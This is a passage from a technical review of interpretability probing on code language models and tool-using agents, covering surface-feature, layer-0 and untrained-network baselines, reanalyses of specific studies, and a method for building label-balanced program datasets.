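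Troshin and Chirkova concluded that the models lack a deeper semantic understanding of code. Their experiment does not show that the models had worked out whether a program was correct, but it is weak evidence that they hadn't. The probe read an average over all the tokens, which could easily hide a fault of one or two tokens, and it was trained on fewer than 1,000 examples. A survey table in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that semantic equivalence is harder to decode, but the experiment used only one contest problem, which is limited support for a claim about programs in general.

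They also tested which parts of the code mattered by hiding one kind of token at a time from PLBART and BERT. Masking punctuation reduced performance most on nearly every task and brought PLBART down to about BERT's level or below. Masking keywords had little effect. Renaming variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on mattered mainly for the task of recovering a name. The Java examples had no line breaks, so braces and semicolons were the main signs of where blocks and statements ended. Masking them would therefore reduce performance whether the model tracked nesting or the probe relied on the punctuation itself.

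### English-only BERT as a baseline

*INSPECT* increased the number of tasks from the original four to 15 and the number of code models to eight. Each task again used 10,000 Java methods with balanced classes. For most tasks, the probe's input was a single vector summarising the whole method. Karmakar and Robbes dropped their node-tagging task, partly because it didn't test whether a probe could generalise to new keywords.

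In the replacement task, a probe assigns keywords, operators and symbols to ten categories, with different members of each category in the training and test sets. It might learn from `int` and `double`, for instance, and then have to classify `float`. This split rules out simple memorising, but the label is still lexical, because it depends on the keyword itself, not on what the keyword does in a particular program. The best code model reached 79.2%, compared with 54.0% for BERT, the largest gap on any of the 15 tasks. Accuracy was highest in the first layer, which fits the idea that related keywords start out with similar embeddings.

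Six other tasks asked whether someone had altered the method. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Alteration | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled type name | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| Comparison operator and assignment operator exchanged | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| Two neighbouring tokens swapped | 51.4% | 71.2% |
| One identifier replaced by another from the method | 54.6% | 71.0% |
| Keyword replaced by a random keyword | 62.4% | 64.3% |
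| Keyword replaced by another of the same category | 61.5% | 65.0% |

Swapping two tokens turns `int foo = 4` into `int = foo 4`. The method still contains the same tokens, so a bag of words can't detect the change, and BERT scored close to chance. CodeBERT scored 71.2% on this task and 95.3% on misspelled types, but the lower score is better evidence that it encodes something beyond vocabulary. That information may still be quite local, because a table of which kinds of token can follow each other would catch most of these swaps. Part of CodeBERT's advantage may also come from its training, which included a task of spotting replaced tokens.

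The scores for random keywords are puzzling because replacing `int` with `for` usually produces code that no parser would accept, yet the best model detected such replacements only 64.3% of the time. The same models did well on tasks about individual tokens, so the summary vector may have limited the scores. If so, low scores on whole-method tasks reflect where the probe read the models more than what the models encode.

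Long methods tend to be more complex, and Karmakar and Robbes noticed that a model could score misleadingly well by predicting high complexity for all of them, so they asked for an exact complexity from 0 to 9 instead of fitting a regression. They also pointed out that PLBART was among the best models at predicting length (86.7%) but among the worst at complexity (25.1%), so length can't fully explain the complexity scores. It might still explain much of them, because 25.1% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, and the best model reached only 39.5%. A classifier given only the token count would measure this directly. The models were also much better at recognising a count of zero than any other count. For a task such as counting `if` statements and loops, a probe can recognise zero from the absence of a few keywords.

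Three of the eight code models did worse overall than BERT. Karmakar and Robbes attributed this to weakness in the code models rather than strength in BERT. All the models receive the same text, so the gap between a code model and BERT mainly measures what training on code has added, not whether the label captures grammar or computation. For the task of detecting misspelled types, that training could have added little more than familiarity with Java's vocabulary.

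### Relations between tokens

A list of words is less useful for predicting how two parts of a program are related, but their positions can help instead. In *Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) reported an early version of the study of control and data dependence discussed above. One of their syntactic tasks was to predict whether two tokens belong to the same statement. They acknowledged that token positions partly solve this task, since nearby tokens are usually in the same statement. Their probe also had a hidden layer, so it could compare the two positions itself.

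In the later version, Ma and colleagues tested seven models and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The coefficient exceeded 0.7 for syntactic pairs, and for CodeBERT it exceeded 0.6 on both control and data dependence. It was lowest for control flow, which they linked to language models' difficulty in reasoning about execution.

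However, the label is a weak test of execution. A control-flow edge joins two statements if the second can run immediately after the first, and these edges also come from static analysis. Lines 2 to 6 of `total` have six edges: 2→3, 3→4, 3→6, 4→5, 4→3 and 5→3. Three of them join one line to the next, as every edge does in code without branches or loops. A probe could therefore predict many edges correctly by checking whether two statements are adjacent.

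Other work also shows that position can be a strong baseline. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) found that pretrained models identified syntactic relations less well than rules that always pick the token a fixed number of places away. In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in earlier studies of attention heads. Those studies had counted only attention weights above 0.3, which excluded more than 99.5% of the weights. At that threshold, the most precise heads often just attended to the next token, which nearly always belongs to the same construct.

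### The dispute over linear encoding

Anand and colleagues' main objection is that linear probes are the wrong tool, because code models encode relations between tokens non-linearly. To show this, they used DirectProbe, which doesn't train a classifier. It divides the training vectors into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and the regions the clusters span don't overlap, then uses these clusters to label held-out examples. If a property is linearly encoded, one cluster per label should be enough.

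One study applied DirectProbe to pairs of tokens from 3,000 Python functions, using models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. In GraphCodeBERT's last layer, DirectProbe needed nine clusters for five syntax-tree distances, four for two sibling labels (whether the tokens share a parent node) and seven for three kinds of data-flow relation.

The way they built the pairs may explain much of this. For siblings and data flow, they placed the two tokens' vectors side by side. As with `if a != b:`, whether the two match can't be computed as a weighted sum of those vectors' entries. Consistent with this, when Troshin and Chirkova replaced their linear probes with a small neural network, the results barely changed except on data-flow edges, where the network did significantly better.

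For tree distance, Anand and colleagues subtracted one vector from the other, because earlier work had found that the squared length of the difference,

(h_i − h_j) · (h_i − h_j),

tracks distance in a tree. This quantity is not linear in the difference. If it tracked tree distance perfectly, and the differences pointed in many directions, pairs at distance 6 would surround pairs at distance 2. One cluster for distance 6 would then overlap the cluster for distance 2, so DirectProbe would have to split it up. Extra clusters are what this kind of encoding would produce.

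Not every model needed them. For pairs of a keyword and an identifier, four of the eight models in the main results had exactly five clusters for the five distances. The study is good evidence that a linear probe on a raw pair of vectors can miss relations, but it provides much less evidence about properties of a single token or line.

Anand and colleagues also concluded that the models' hidden states don't separate different types of identifier. In a Python function header, the function's name is at tree distance 2 from `def`, an ordinary parameter at distance 3 and a parameter with a default value at distance 4, so tree distance partly reflects an identifier's role. For GraphCodeBERT, accuracy on keyword–identifier pairs was 79% at distance 2, 68% at distance 3 and 52% at distance 4. When the second token could be of any kind, accuracy at those distances was 84%, 78% and 67%.

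In *INSPECT*, by contrast, probes sorted identifiers into packages, classes, methods and variables with up to 79.5% accuracy. The two results are compatible, because those identifiers appeared without any surrounding code, and Java's naming conventions reveal the category of many of them. Anand and colleagues' task required using the context. They also argued that models which can't distinguish these structures can't follow the flow of a program. That goes well beyond the evidence, because their labels all come from the text and the accuracies above are for the last layer only, where Ma and colleagues saw performance on some syntactic tasks drop sharply.

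### The cheapest predictor for each label

The table below pairs each main label with the simplest predictor that seems plausible for it. "Not measured" means the probe's margin over that predictor is unknown.

| Study | Label | Claimed level | Cheapest predictor | Margin over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmakar and Robbes (2021) | Misspelled type name | Semantic | List of misspellings | None: the list would be nearly perfect |
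| Karmakar and Robbes (2021) | Cyclomatic complexity | Structural | Count of branching tokens | Negative: the best probe reached 46.70% |
| Troshin and Chirkova | Path to a token in the tree | Syntactic | Most common path for that token | Clear: lowest probe error 1.1% |
| Troshin and Chirkova | Variable declared | Scope | Always "yes" (90%) | 8.6 points |
| Troshin and Chirkova | Accepted submission | Semantic | Bag of words | Very small |
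| *INSPECT* | Category of an unseen keyword | Syntactic | Similarity of embeddings | Not measured; 25.2 points over BERT |
| *INSPECT* | Neighbouring tokens swapped | Semantic | Table of permitted neighbours | Not measured; 19.8 points over BERT |
| Ma and colleagues | Tokens in the same statement | Syntactic | Distance in the text | Not measured |
| Ma and colleagues | Control-flow edge | Semantic | Whether statements are adjacent | Not measured |
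| Anand and colleagues | Tree distance | Syntactic | Distance in the text | Not measured |

The results are strongest for syntax and scope. Of the four labels the researchers called semantic, only the contest verdict depends on running a program, and a bag of words predicted it almost as well as the models did. Jin and Rinard instead took their labels from program states during actual runs.

### What carries over to current models

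The simplest predictor depends on the label and the dataset, so probing a larger model doesn't remove these weaknesses. Researchers also still use these labels. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) reuses Anand and colleagues' three tasks to compare a transformer with a state-space model, and treats data-flow edges as the semantic task.

The low scores are a much poorer guide to current models. Most code models now generate text from left to right, and Karmakar and Robbes excluded two such models from *INSPECT* because they scored so badly. Troshin and Chirkova compared the two halves of CodeT5, an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that sees only earlier tokens. When probed for wrongly used variables, the encoder had an error of 4.6% and the decoder 17.6%. Evidence of a mistake often comes later in the code, so a probe at a later position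 might do better.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Anand and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters encoded syntax less well than smaller ones, and Ma and colleagues saw no clear advantage for StarCoder (15 billion parameters) or CodeLlama (7 billion). But these models also differed from the small ones in architecture and training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size. In the much newer coding agents that Silva and colleagues studied, behaviour was easier to read than syntax, the reverse of the early pattern, though the skewed parsing labels may be part of the reason. The probes for behaviour also kept much of their accuracy on a benchmark they hadn't been trained on.

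The best layer to probe may have changed too. Troshin and Chirkova usually got their best results on syntax from the middle layers. Yin et al. found that in newer models the middle layers were the least sensitive to renamed variables and kept less fine-grained syntactic detail than the other layers. A researcher who chose a layer based on the early studies could therefore miss syntax that a current model encodes in other layers.

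## Baselines from embeddings, untrained networks and surface features

The early studies lacked baseline comparisons that would have taken little computing. To run one, a researcher trains the same kind of classifier on the same examples and split, but replaces the model's activations with something simpler. Each replacement tests a different rival explanation for the probe's score.

| Baseline | Input to the classifier | Rival explanation it tests | What a gain over it leaves open |
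|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 at one token | Embedding of the token the probe reads | Which token is there | Any use of context, including grammar |
| Layer 0 averaged | Mean of all embeddings in the snippet | Which tokens occur, and how often | Order and nesting |
| Bag of words or character n-grams | Counts of tokens or short strings | Vocabulary, parts of names, short phrases | Longer-range order and nesting |
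| Position and length | A few numbers | Where the example is and how long it is | Everything else in the text |
| Untrained network | Activations of the same architecture with random weights | Mixing that needs no training | Anything training added, including grammar |

### The embedding of one token

At layer 0, every occurrence of a token has the same vector. In the function `total`, `x` occurs once on line 2, twice on line 5 and once on line 6, so the answers to "is this token inside the loop?" are no, yes, yes, no. A layer-0 probe has to give the same answer for all four, so it is right at most twice. In general, it can't do better than choosing the most common label for each token, which is the baseline Troshin and Chirkova used for a token's path through the syntax tree.

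By a later layer, attention may have brought information about the `for` on line 3 to both occurrences on line 5. A probe there could get all four right, and its accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%, even though the label is purely structural. Grammar depends on context as much as computation does, so a rise above layer 0 at one token shows only that the model has mixed in context and doesn't distinguish grammar from computation.

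*AST-Probe*, for example, uses a probe to reconstruct a program's syntax tree from the token vectors. Its F1 score combines the share of predicted constructs that are correct with the share of real constructs that the probe finds. On Python, the F1 score was 0.357 from CodeBERT's embeddings and 0.751 from its fifth layer, more than doubling for a purely syntactic label. Even RoBERTa, which was trained only on English text, reached 0.684.

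An embedding baseline can be too weak when the probe reads the last token of the prompt, as it does in many studies. A chat format usually ends every prompt with the same token, so layer 0 holds the same vector for every example. The baseline then can't beat the base rate, and any success at a later layer looks like a large gain. Averaging the embeddings of the whole prompt gives a fairer comparison.

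Many tokenizers have separate tokens for runs of four, eight and twelve spaces. In Python, a layer-0 probe on the indentation token can therefore read the nesting depth directly, so a structural label may be available before any attention head has run.

Layer numbering also varies. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), which probes for the answers to questions about short Python programs, starts counting at the output of the first transformer layer, so its layer 0 already includes context. A researcher who used that layer 0 as an embedding baseline would underestimate what the later layers add. A quick check is to compare the vectors of the same token in two different programs. They are identical at the embedding layer, except in models such as BERT that add a position vector to each embedding.

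### Averaged embeddings and word counts

Averaging the layer-0 vectors over a snippet gives a linear probe almost the same information as a list of word counts. If a snippet has T tokens, token v occurs n(v) times and its embedding is e(v), then the probe's score is

w · (1/T) Σ n(v) e(v) + b = (1/T) Σ n(v) [w · e(v)] + b

An embedding-level probe is a bag-of-words classifier that gives each token v the weight w · e(v), the dot product of the probe's weight vector and the token's embedding. It often scores about the same as a classifier trained on word counts. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) classifies descriptions into ten emotions, and reports 54.5% accuracy for the embedding-level probe and 54.6% for word counts. The best probe, at layer 11, reached 63.6%. Since guessing gives 10%, vocabulary alone could account for about five-sixths of that probe's advantage over chance.

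A bag of words has no weight for tokens that never occur in training, but a layer-0 probe can still score them because similar tokens tend to have similar embeddings. If the probe has learned that `for` indicates a "yes", it will probably treat `while` the same way. Keeping the test vocabulary out of the training set therefore prevents the bag of words from succeeding, but not necessarily the embedding probe.

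A good surface baseline includes more than single words. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) probed four language models at the last prompt token for what a user's request would require, such as outside information or an action that changes something. One baseline counted single words and adjacent pairs using TF-IDF, which gives more weight to terms that are rare across the dataset. Another added all strings of three to five characters, and a third used an off-the-shelf sentence encoder. All three were trained on the same 1,600 requests as the probes. Character strings are useful for code because they pick up operators such as `!=` and parts of names, such as `err` in `error_count`.

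Choo and colleagues also built a test set of 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. One asks how many cables are on a list in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a live inventory, but the number is in the request. On this set the probes beat the strongest baseline by about 20 to 24 percentage points. This lead is more convincing than one on ordinary examples, where wording and label usually agree. It may be somewhat inflated, because a request entered the set only if another language model independently predicted its label, which favours requests that are easy for language models to interpret.

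The same kind of label can be predictable from word counts in one dataset and not in another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.90–0.98 for detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For sentiment they reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that used model activations. The word-count score for toxicity fell from 0.904 with about 5,000 labels to 0.836 with 500, so a text baseline trained on fewer labels than the probe would make the probe look better than it is.

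Some studies require probes to beat a baseline by a minimum margin. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), one of the probes has to beat word counts by at least 10 percentage points. Such a rule helps, but an average margin can hide differences between classes. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probes for types of reasoning step in a model's written reasoning. Its probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models, but the text-only classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, which tend to use stock phrases.

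### Position and length

Position and length baselines need only a few numbers, such as the line number, the number of tokens, or the distance between two statements. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* compares a probe that predicts whether a first attempt will pass with a classifier given only the prompt's length. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, and the length classifier had 0.657. More flexible classifiers did no better with length, so the baseline was not low merely because it was linear.

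The study then removed the effect of prompt length from the activations. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the vector, it fitted a regression on length using the training examples, then subtracted the prediction from both training and test vectors. A new probe trained on the remainder reached 0.842, so length explains little of the original score. But the subtraction removes only the linear effects of length. Other surface signs of a hard task, such as particular words in the problem statement, remain in the vectors.

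Another option is to compare only examples at similar positions. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* divided each chain of reasoning into fifths and scored its probes within each fifth. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973, so the probes weren't simply distinguishing early steps from late ones. The same method works for code if lines are grouped by depth or distance from the start of a function and each group has enough examples of both labels.

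### Reading an accuracy-by-layer curve

Many studies fit a separate probe at each layer and plot the scores. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026), a post on a personal website, gives a small but clear example. It uses Gemma 3 1B, an open Google model with 26 layers, and averages the activations over all tokens.

One probe classified adjectives in fixed templates as positive or negative. None of the 48 test examples used an adjective from the training set, yet accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0. It remained at 1.000 for most of the network and fell to 0.96–0.98 in the deepest layers. "Glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned from one can classify the other.

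For a second probe, Leung made the label depend on both the adjective and whether it was negated. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" are positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" are negative, so neither the adjective nor the negation alone predicts the label.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on negated sentiment | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

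With 64 test examples, chance alone would move these scores by about six points either way, so the increase is only clear from layer 4 onwards.

Both probes reach 100%. The flat curve means that the label was already readable from the embeddings, so the score is not evidence that later layers computed anything. The other curve rises because the layers had to combine words before a linear probe could read the answer. Leung cautions that the curve shows when the label becomes readable to this probe, not which parts of the model produce it.

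The rise doesn't show that anything deeper than local context was involved. Leung's baseline counted only single tokens, but a classifier that counted pairs of adjacent words, such as "not wonderful", could solve the task for any pair in its training data.

The shape of a curve also depends on which token positions the probe uses. If all the templates had ended with a full stop and Leung had probed that position instead of averaging, accuracy on plain sentiment would also have started at 50%, because the full stop has the same vector in every example at layer 0. Accuracy would then have risen as attention moved information about the adjective to the full stop, so a purely lexical label would have produced the curve that seems to indicate composition. Any study that probes a single position should therefore also plot the score for averaged embeddings.

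Leung reports that selectivity, the probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on labels shuffled across examples, peaked at 0.73 for plain sentiment. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, the shuffled control must have scored 0.27 or less at that layer, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This suggests a noisy control on a small test set, and averaging over many shuffles would have made the control more reliable.

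### How long token identity persists

Token identity can still help a probe long after layer 0. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) fitted probes at every layer of 25 language models, covering six languages. The probes predicted a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and grammatical features such as tense and number. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with 0.8–1.0 accuracy in the early layers. This accuracy fell with depth, most in models like BERT and least in left-to-right models with more than five billion parameters. Accuracy on grammatical features stayed near 0.9–1.0 throughout.

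Their selectivity for the dictionary form was close to zero at all depths, as expected if the layers keep words clearly distinct. This raises a concern about lexical leakage, because the same activations would support many other word-by-word shortcuts.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the exact input token at each position and found a less steady pattern. Accuracy was high in the early layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered before falling again near the end. The two studies used different tasks and texts, which may explain why accuracy recovered in only one.

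Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a sentence's vector was more similar to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence that shared most of its words but meant something else. Errors caused by shared words occurred at all depths and were most common in the middle layers, where the token probes did worst. A layer with a low score for token identity can therefore still be affected by lexical confounds, because its vectors may depend heavily on wording even when the exact token is hard to recover.

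These experiments used natural language, but code models also retain surface information. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that probes could identify a snippet's programming language throughout the network. If a dataset mixes C and Python and most of its faulty programs are in C, a probe at any depth could use the programming language to predict faults. Conditional probing at every layer, with the token embeddings and the programming language in the baseline, would test for this.

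### Untrained networks

An untrained-network baseline measures how much of the score the architecture could produce without learning. Randomising every weight, including the embeddings, removes everything the model learned, while randomising only the transformer layers keeps the trained embeddings and so tests whether the later layers needed training. *AST-Probe* put random layers on top of CodeBERT's trained embeddings, which changed the F1 score from 0.357 to 0.371 on Python and from 0.366 to 0.364 on JavaScript. Nearly all the improvement in CodeBERT's real layers therefore came from training. But the model had learned grammar from that training, so this baseline can't separate grammar from computation either.

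A probe on an untrained network sometimes does much better than a probe on its embeddings. The network's attention heads still mix information across tokens, even though their weights are random. Each position receives an average of earlier tokens, and the position encoding makes that average depend on where the tokens are. The feed-forward networks then apply a non-linear function to randomly weighted sums of the result.

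In the line `if a != b:` again, where each variable is 0 or 1, one unit might happen to compute max(0, a − b) and another max(0, b − a). Their sum is 0 when the values are equal and 1 when they differ, so a linear probe can read the answer even though nobody trained the network to compare anything. The units don't have to compute these functions exactly, because the probe can combine thousands of roughly suitable units.

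Some researchers use this effect deliberately. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), a study of speech models, describes reservoir computing, in which a signal passes through a random network and only the final readout is trained. Random layers also tend to keep similar inputs similar. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives this as the reason its method for finding interpretable features scored 0.60–0.68 on untrained models, above the chance level of 0.5. The method scored 0.76–0.84 on the trained versions.

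A single untrained network provides only one comparison, and another set of random weights might score higher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, proposes a formal test. The researcher fits the same probe to B random networks and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

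p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks it can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01. With one it can't go below 0.5.

The paper applied this test to BERT, using 100 random networks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every trained layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. Random networks can do well on this task because random embeddings still give every word its own vector, so averaging them amounts to a rough word count. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The paper points out that the other layers may still encode parts of speech, since much of this information comes from the tokens and survives random processing.

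Random layers can also make a label harder for a probe to predict. In a third experiment from the paper, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from the language model Pythia's representations of their names. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers scored clearly higher. But a trained model could score above 38% without adding anything to its embeddings, so a study that keeps the trained embeddings should also report the layer-0 score.

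### A worked case: dependencies between tool calls

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, ran nearly all of these baselines on a single result. They used Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent that answers requests in a simulated shop by calling functions. The label is whether a later call uses a value that an earlier one returned. For example, one call may look up a user and return an ID, which a later call uses to fetch an order.

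The dataset contained 1,129 pairs of calls, 286 of them linked, from 105 conversations. Each call was represented by the residual-stream vector just after it, averaged over seven layers. The probe was a logistic regression on the two calls' vectors, concatenated. It was tested on each conversation in turn after training on the other 104.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.869 |
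| Activations, labels shuffled (highest of 500 runs) | 0.565 |
| Position | 0.792 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and shared strings | 0.830 |
| Untrained network's activations | 0.755 |
| Untrained network's activations and position | 0.738 |
| Activations and position | 0.869 |

Position accounts for most of the result, which would look overwhelming if the shuffled labels were the only control. The position baseline uses five numbers: the places of the two calls in the sequence, the distance between them, the total number of calls, and how far through the sequence the later one comes. It does well because most conversations follow the same routine of finding the user, fetching the order, and changing or cancelling it. Adding activations to position raised the AUROC by 0.0775 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.127). This gain is a much better measure of the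 activations' contribution than the 0.869.

The gain shrank to 0.041 when the baseline also included tool names. The activations beat a baseline of position, tool names and shared strings by 0.039. Sun and Kazakov call this last baseline a ceiling for surface form, which is too strong, because they defined two calls as linked if at least four consecutive characters of the first call's output reappear in the second call's arguments. A program that applied this rule to the text would score 1.0. The comparison therefore shows that the link is easier to read from the activations than from one set of 36 text features, but it doesn't show that the link depends on anything beyond the text.

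They also relabelled the pairs, counting only exact matches between ID fields, which excluded accidental overlaps. The gain over position rose to 0.289, so accidental overlap is unlikely to explain the result. However, a simple program could still produce the new labels by comparing IDs.

Architecture alone can produce a rising curve. The untrained model's embedding layer scored 0.533, close to chance, but its activations across several layers scored 0.755. Sun and Kazakov attribute the increase to position encoding, whose effects spread through the random layers. The five position numbers did better than any version of the untrained network, which fits this explanation. Adding the untrained activations to those numbers lowered the score by 0.053, probably because the 10,240 mostly uninformative inputs led the probe to overfit.

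Sun and Kazakov put the effect of training at 0.131, the difference between 0.869 and 0.738. Part of that difference arises because the untrained activations make the probe perform worse, so 0.0775 is the more cautious estimate.

A strong baseline can also leave too little room to measure a gain. Sun and Kazakov repeated the analysis for indirect links, where a value passes through one or more calls in between. The position baseline scored 0.805 on the benchmark ToolHop, and the activations scored 0.161 higher. On ComplexFuncBench, position scored 0.872 and the activations scored 0.060 higher. On TaskBench, where the model plans all its calls at once, position scored 0.891 and the activations did no better. The order of the calls already predicts most of the links in TaskBench, so this result doesn't show that the model fails to represent them.

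### A layer-0 score far below chance

Sun and Kazakov also fitted a probe to each layer separately. The AUROC was 0.205 at layer 0 and 0.864 at layer 14, and it peaked at 0.875 at layer 41. The layer 0 score is far below 0.5, so the probe there usually ranked linked pairs below unlinked ones. Reversing its predictions would give 1 − 0.205 = 0.795, and they conclude that the embeddings already carry information about the links. But the decision to reverse the predictions used the test labels, so 0.795 isn't an ordinary held-out score.

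The way they split the data might have caused the reversal. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe’er and Korem, 2025) describes how this happens when researchers test on one example at a time. Suppose that 50 of 100 examples are positive. The training set is then 49.5% positive when the test example is positive, and 50.5% positive when it is negative. A model that finds no pattern predicts roughly the average of its training labels, so it gives every positive example a slightly lower score than every negative one. On random data, where a fair test would give an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

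That is very close to 0.205, and leaving out a whole conversation with many links could shift the average in the same way. However, Sun and Kazakov gave both classes equal total weight during training, which should offset much of the shift. The untrained model's layer 0 also scored 0.533 under the same procedure.

Their own explanation has difficulties too, because random embeddings also give each token its own vector. If the links could be read from the tokens, they should have been readable from the untrained layer 0 as well. The cause remains unclear, so neither 0.795 nor chance is a safe reading of the layer-0 result. Calculating the AUROC within each held-out conversation would help to settle the question. As another remedy for single examples, Austin and colleagues suggest removing a random training example with the opposite label each time, so that the average never changes.

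### Moving the probe without moving the agent

Finally, Sun and Kazakov tested whether the information the probe reads affects later processing. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They found 80 pairs of conversations that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one link, then replaced the vector at the earlier call with the one from the other conversation.

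If the probe reads the vector a researcher has just replaced, its output will change almost automatically. Even so, replacing the layer-0 vector had no effect at all, probably because both conversations had the same token at that position. To avoid the circularity, Sun and Kazakov also let the model continue from the patched vector and applied the probe at the later, unpatched call.

Patching layer 57 moved the probe's output towards the other conversation in 87.5% of pairs, though only by 0.0082 on average. Patching layer 41 moved it the opposite way by 0.0113, and patching layer 14 had no clear effect. Sun and Kazakov had decided in advance that one positive result in a middle or late layer would be enough. One positive, one negative and one unclear result are fairly weak evidence that the information carries forward. In Llama-3.3-70B, two later layers gave positive results and an earlier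 one gave a negative result.

The patch did not change which tool the agent called next in either model. The agent could still attend to the original text of the earlier output, so it may not have needed the patched vector. A larger change, or one made at several positions, might have had an effect. The experiment gives no evidence that the agent uses the representation to choose its next call.

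## Choosing labels that grammar cannot supply

A baseline shows how much of a probe's score could come from the tokens or the layout. When nearly all of it could, there is little left to measure. In the loop example, knowing only whether a line is inside a loop predicts 97% of the labels for "does this line run more than once?", so even a perfect record of the program's behaviour could add only three percentage points. A researcher who can generate programs can do better by building the dataset so that neither grammar nor any single token predicts the label.

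### The balance condition

A program's skeleton is its syntax tree with the names and literal values hidden. The lines `x = 3` and `count = 70` have the same skeleton. The conditions `a > b` and `a < b` have different ones, because the operator belongs to the tree. For a label Y, the aim is

P(Y | skeleton) = P(Y)

so that someone who sees only the skeleton can't beat the base rate. Individual tokens shouldn't help either, so for the token at each position i,

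P(Y | skeleton, token i) = P(Y)

A dataset that meets the token condition also meets the skeleton condition, but many datasets meet only the skeleton condition.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a general way to see what balancing achieves. Garg places each probe score between a floor, the best score obtainable from some simple inputs chosen in advance, and a ceiling, the best obtainable from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the useful quantity is

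share of headroom recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the loop example the floor is 97% and the ceiling is 100%, so a probe that scores 98.5% has recovered half of a three-point gap. Balanced labels lower the floor to the base rate. If the prompt contains both the program and its input, the ceiling is 100%, so the gap runs from the base rate to 100%.

Garg's test case shows why a probe's score should be compared with both a floor and a ceiling. Small transformers learned to combine the results of several studies, and a probe read off the studies' total precision. On a different kind of data, the share of variance the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score reflects less informative data rather than a worse representation.

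### A recipe

1. Write a skeleton and mark the places where a name, a literal or an input can vary.
2. Fill those places at random, drawing names from one shared pool so that no name goes with a particular label.
3. Run every program and take the label from the run.
4. Keep equal numbers of each label within each skeleton, and check that the labels also balance for every value at every position.
5. Split the data so that the test skeletons and test vocabulary don't occur in training.
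6. Fit the baselines. Layer 0, word counts, position and length should all score at the base rate, and any that doesn't has found a leak.

The fourth step is the hardest, because balancing the labels can unbalance the tokens. Suppose the label is the sum of two digits and the researcher discards programs until every sum is equally common. A sum of 0 requires two zeros, so a 0 in the program now strongly suggests a small sum. Choosing a computation whose results are equally common without discarding programs is usually easier.

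### Comparing two numbers

Comparing two numbers seems a natural choice, since the answer depends on both of them:

```
1  a = 3
2  b = 1
3  r = 0
4  if a > b:
5      r = 9
```

The label is whether line 5 runs, and the probe reads the colon at the end of line 4. The colon has the same embedding in every program, so layer 0 there is no help. Let `a` and `b` take distinct values from 1 to 4. This gives 12 programs, and line 5 runs in six of them, so the skeleton says nothing about the label. But the value of `a` says a great deal:

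| Value of `a` | Line 5 runs | Best guess from `a` alone | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | no | 3 |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | no | 2 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | yes | 2 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | yes | 3 |

Reading `a` alone gets 10 of 12 right, or 83%. A wider range of numbers helps only a little. With values from 1 to 100, the same strategy is still right 75% of the time.

A linear probe that has both numbers can solve the task itself. Its weights can map each digit's embedding to the digit's value and compute a − b, which is positive exactly when line 5 runs. If attention heads copy the two numbers to the colon, a probe there can therefore reach 100% without the model having compared them. The averaged layer-0 baseline would not reveal this, because swapping 3 and 1 flips the label but leaves the average embedding unchanged. That baseline scores exactly 50%, so the later rise to 100% looks like computation.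 A fairer baseline gives the probe the embeddings of both literals side by side.

### When two flags differ

Now suppose `a` and `b` are each `True` or `False`, and line 4 becomes `if a != b:`. Line 5 then runs when exactly one flag is true, a condition called exclusive-or.

| `a` | `b` | Line 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| False | False | no |
| False | True | yes |
| True | False | yes |
| True | True | no |

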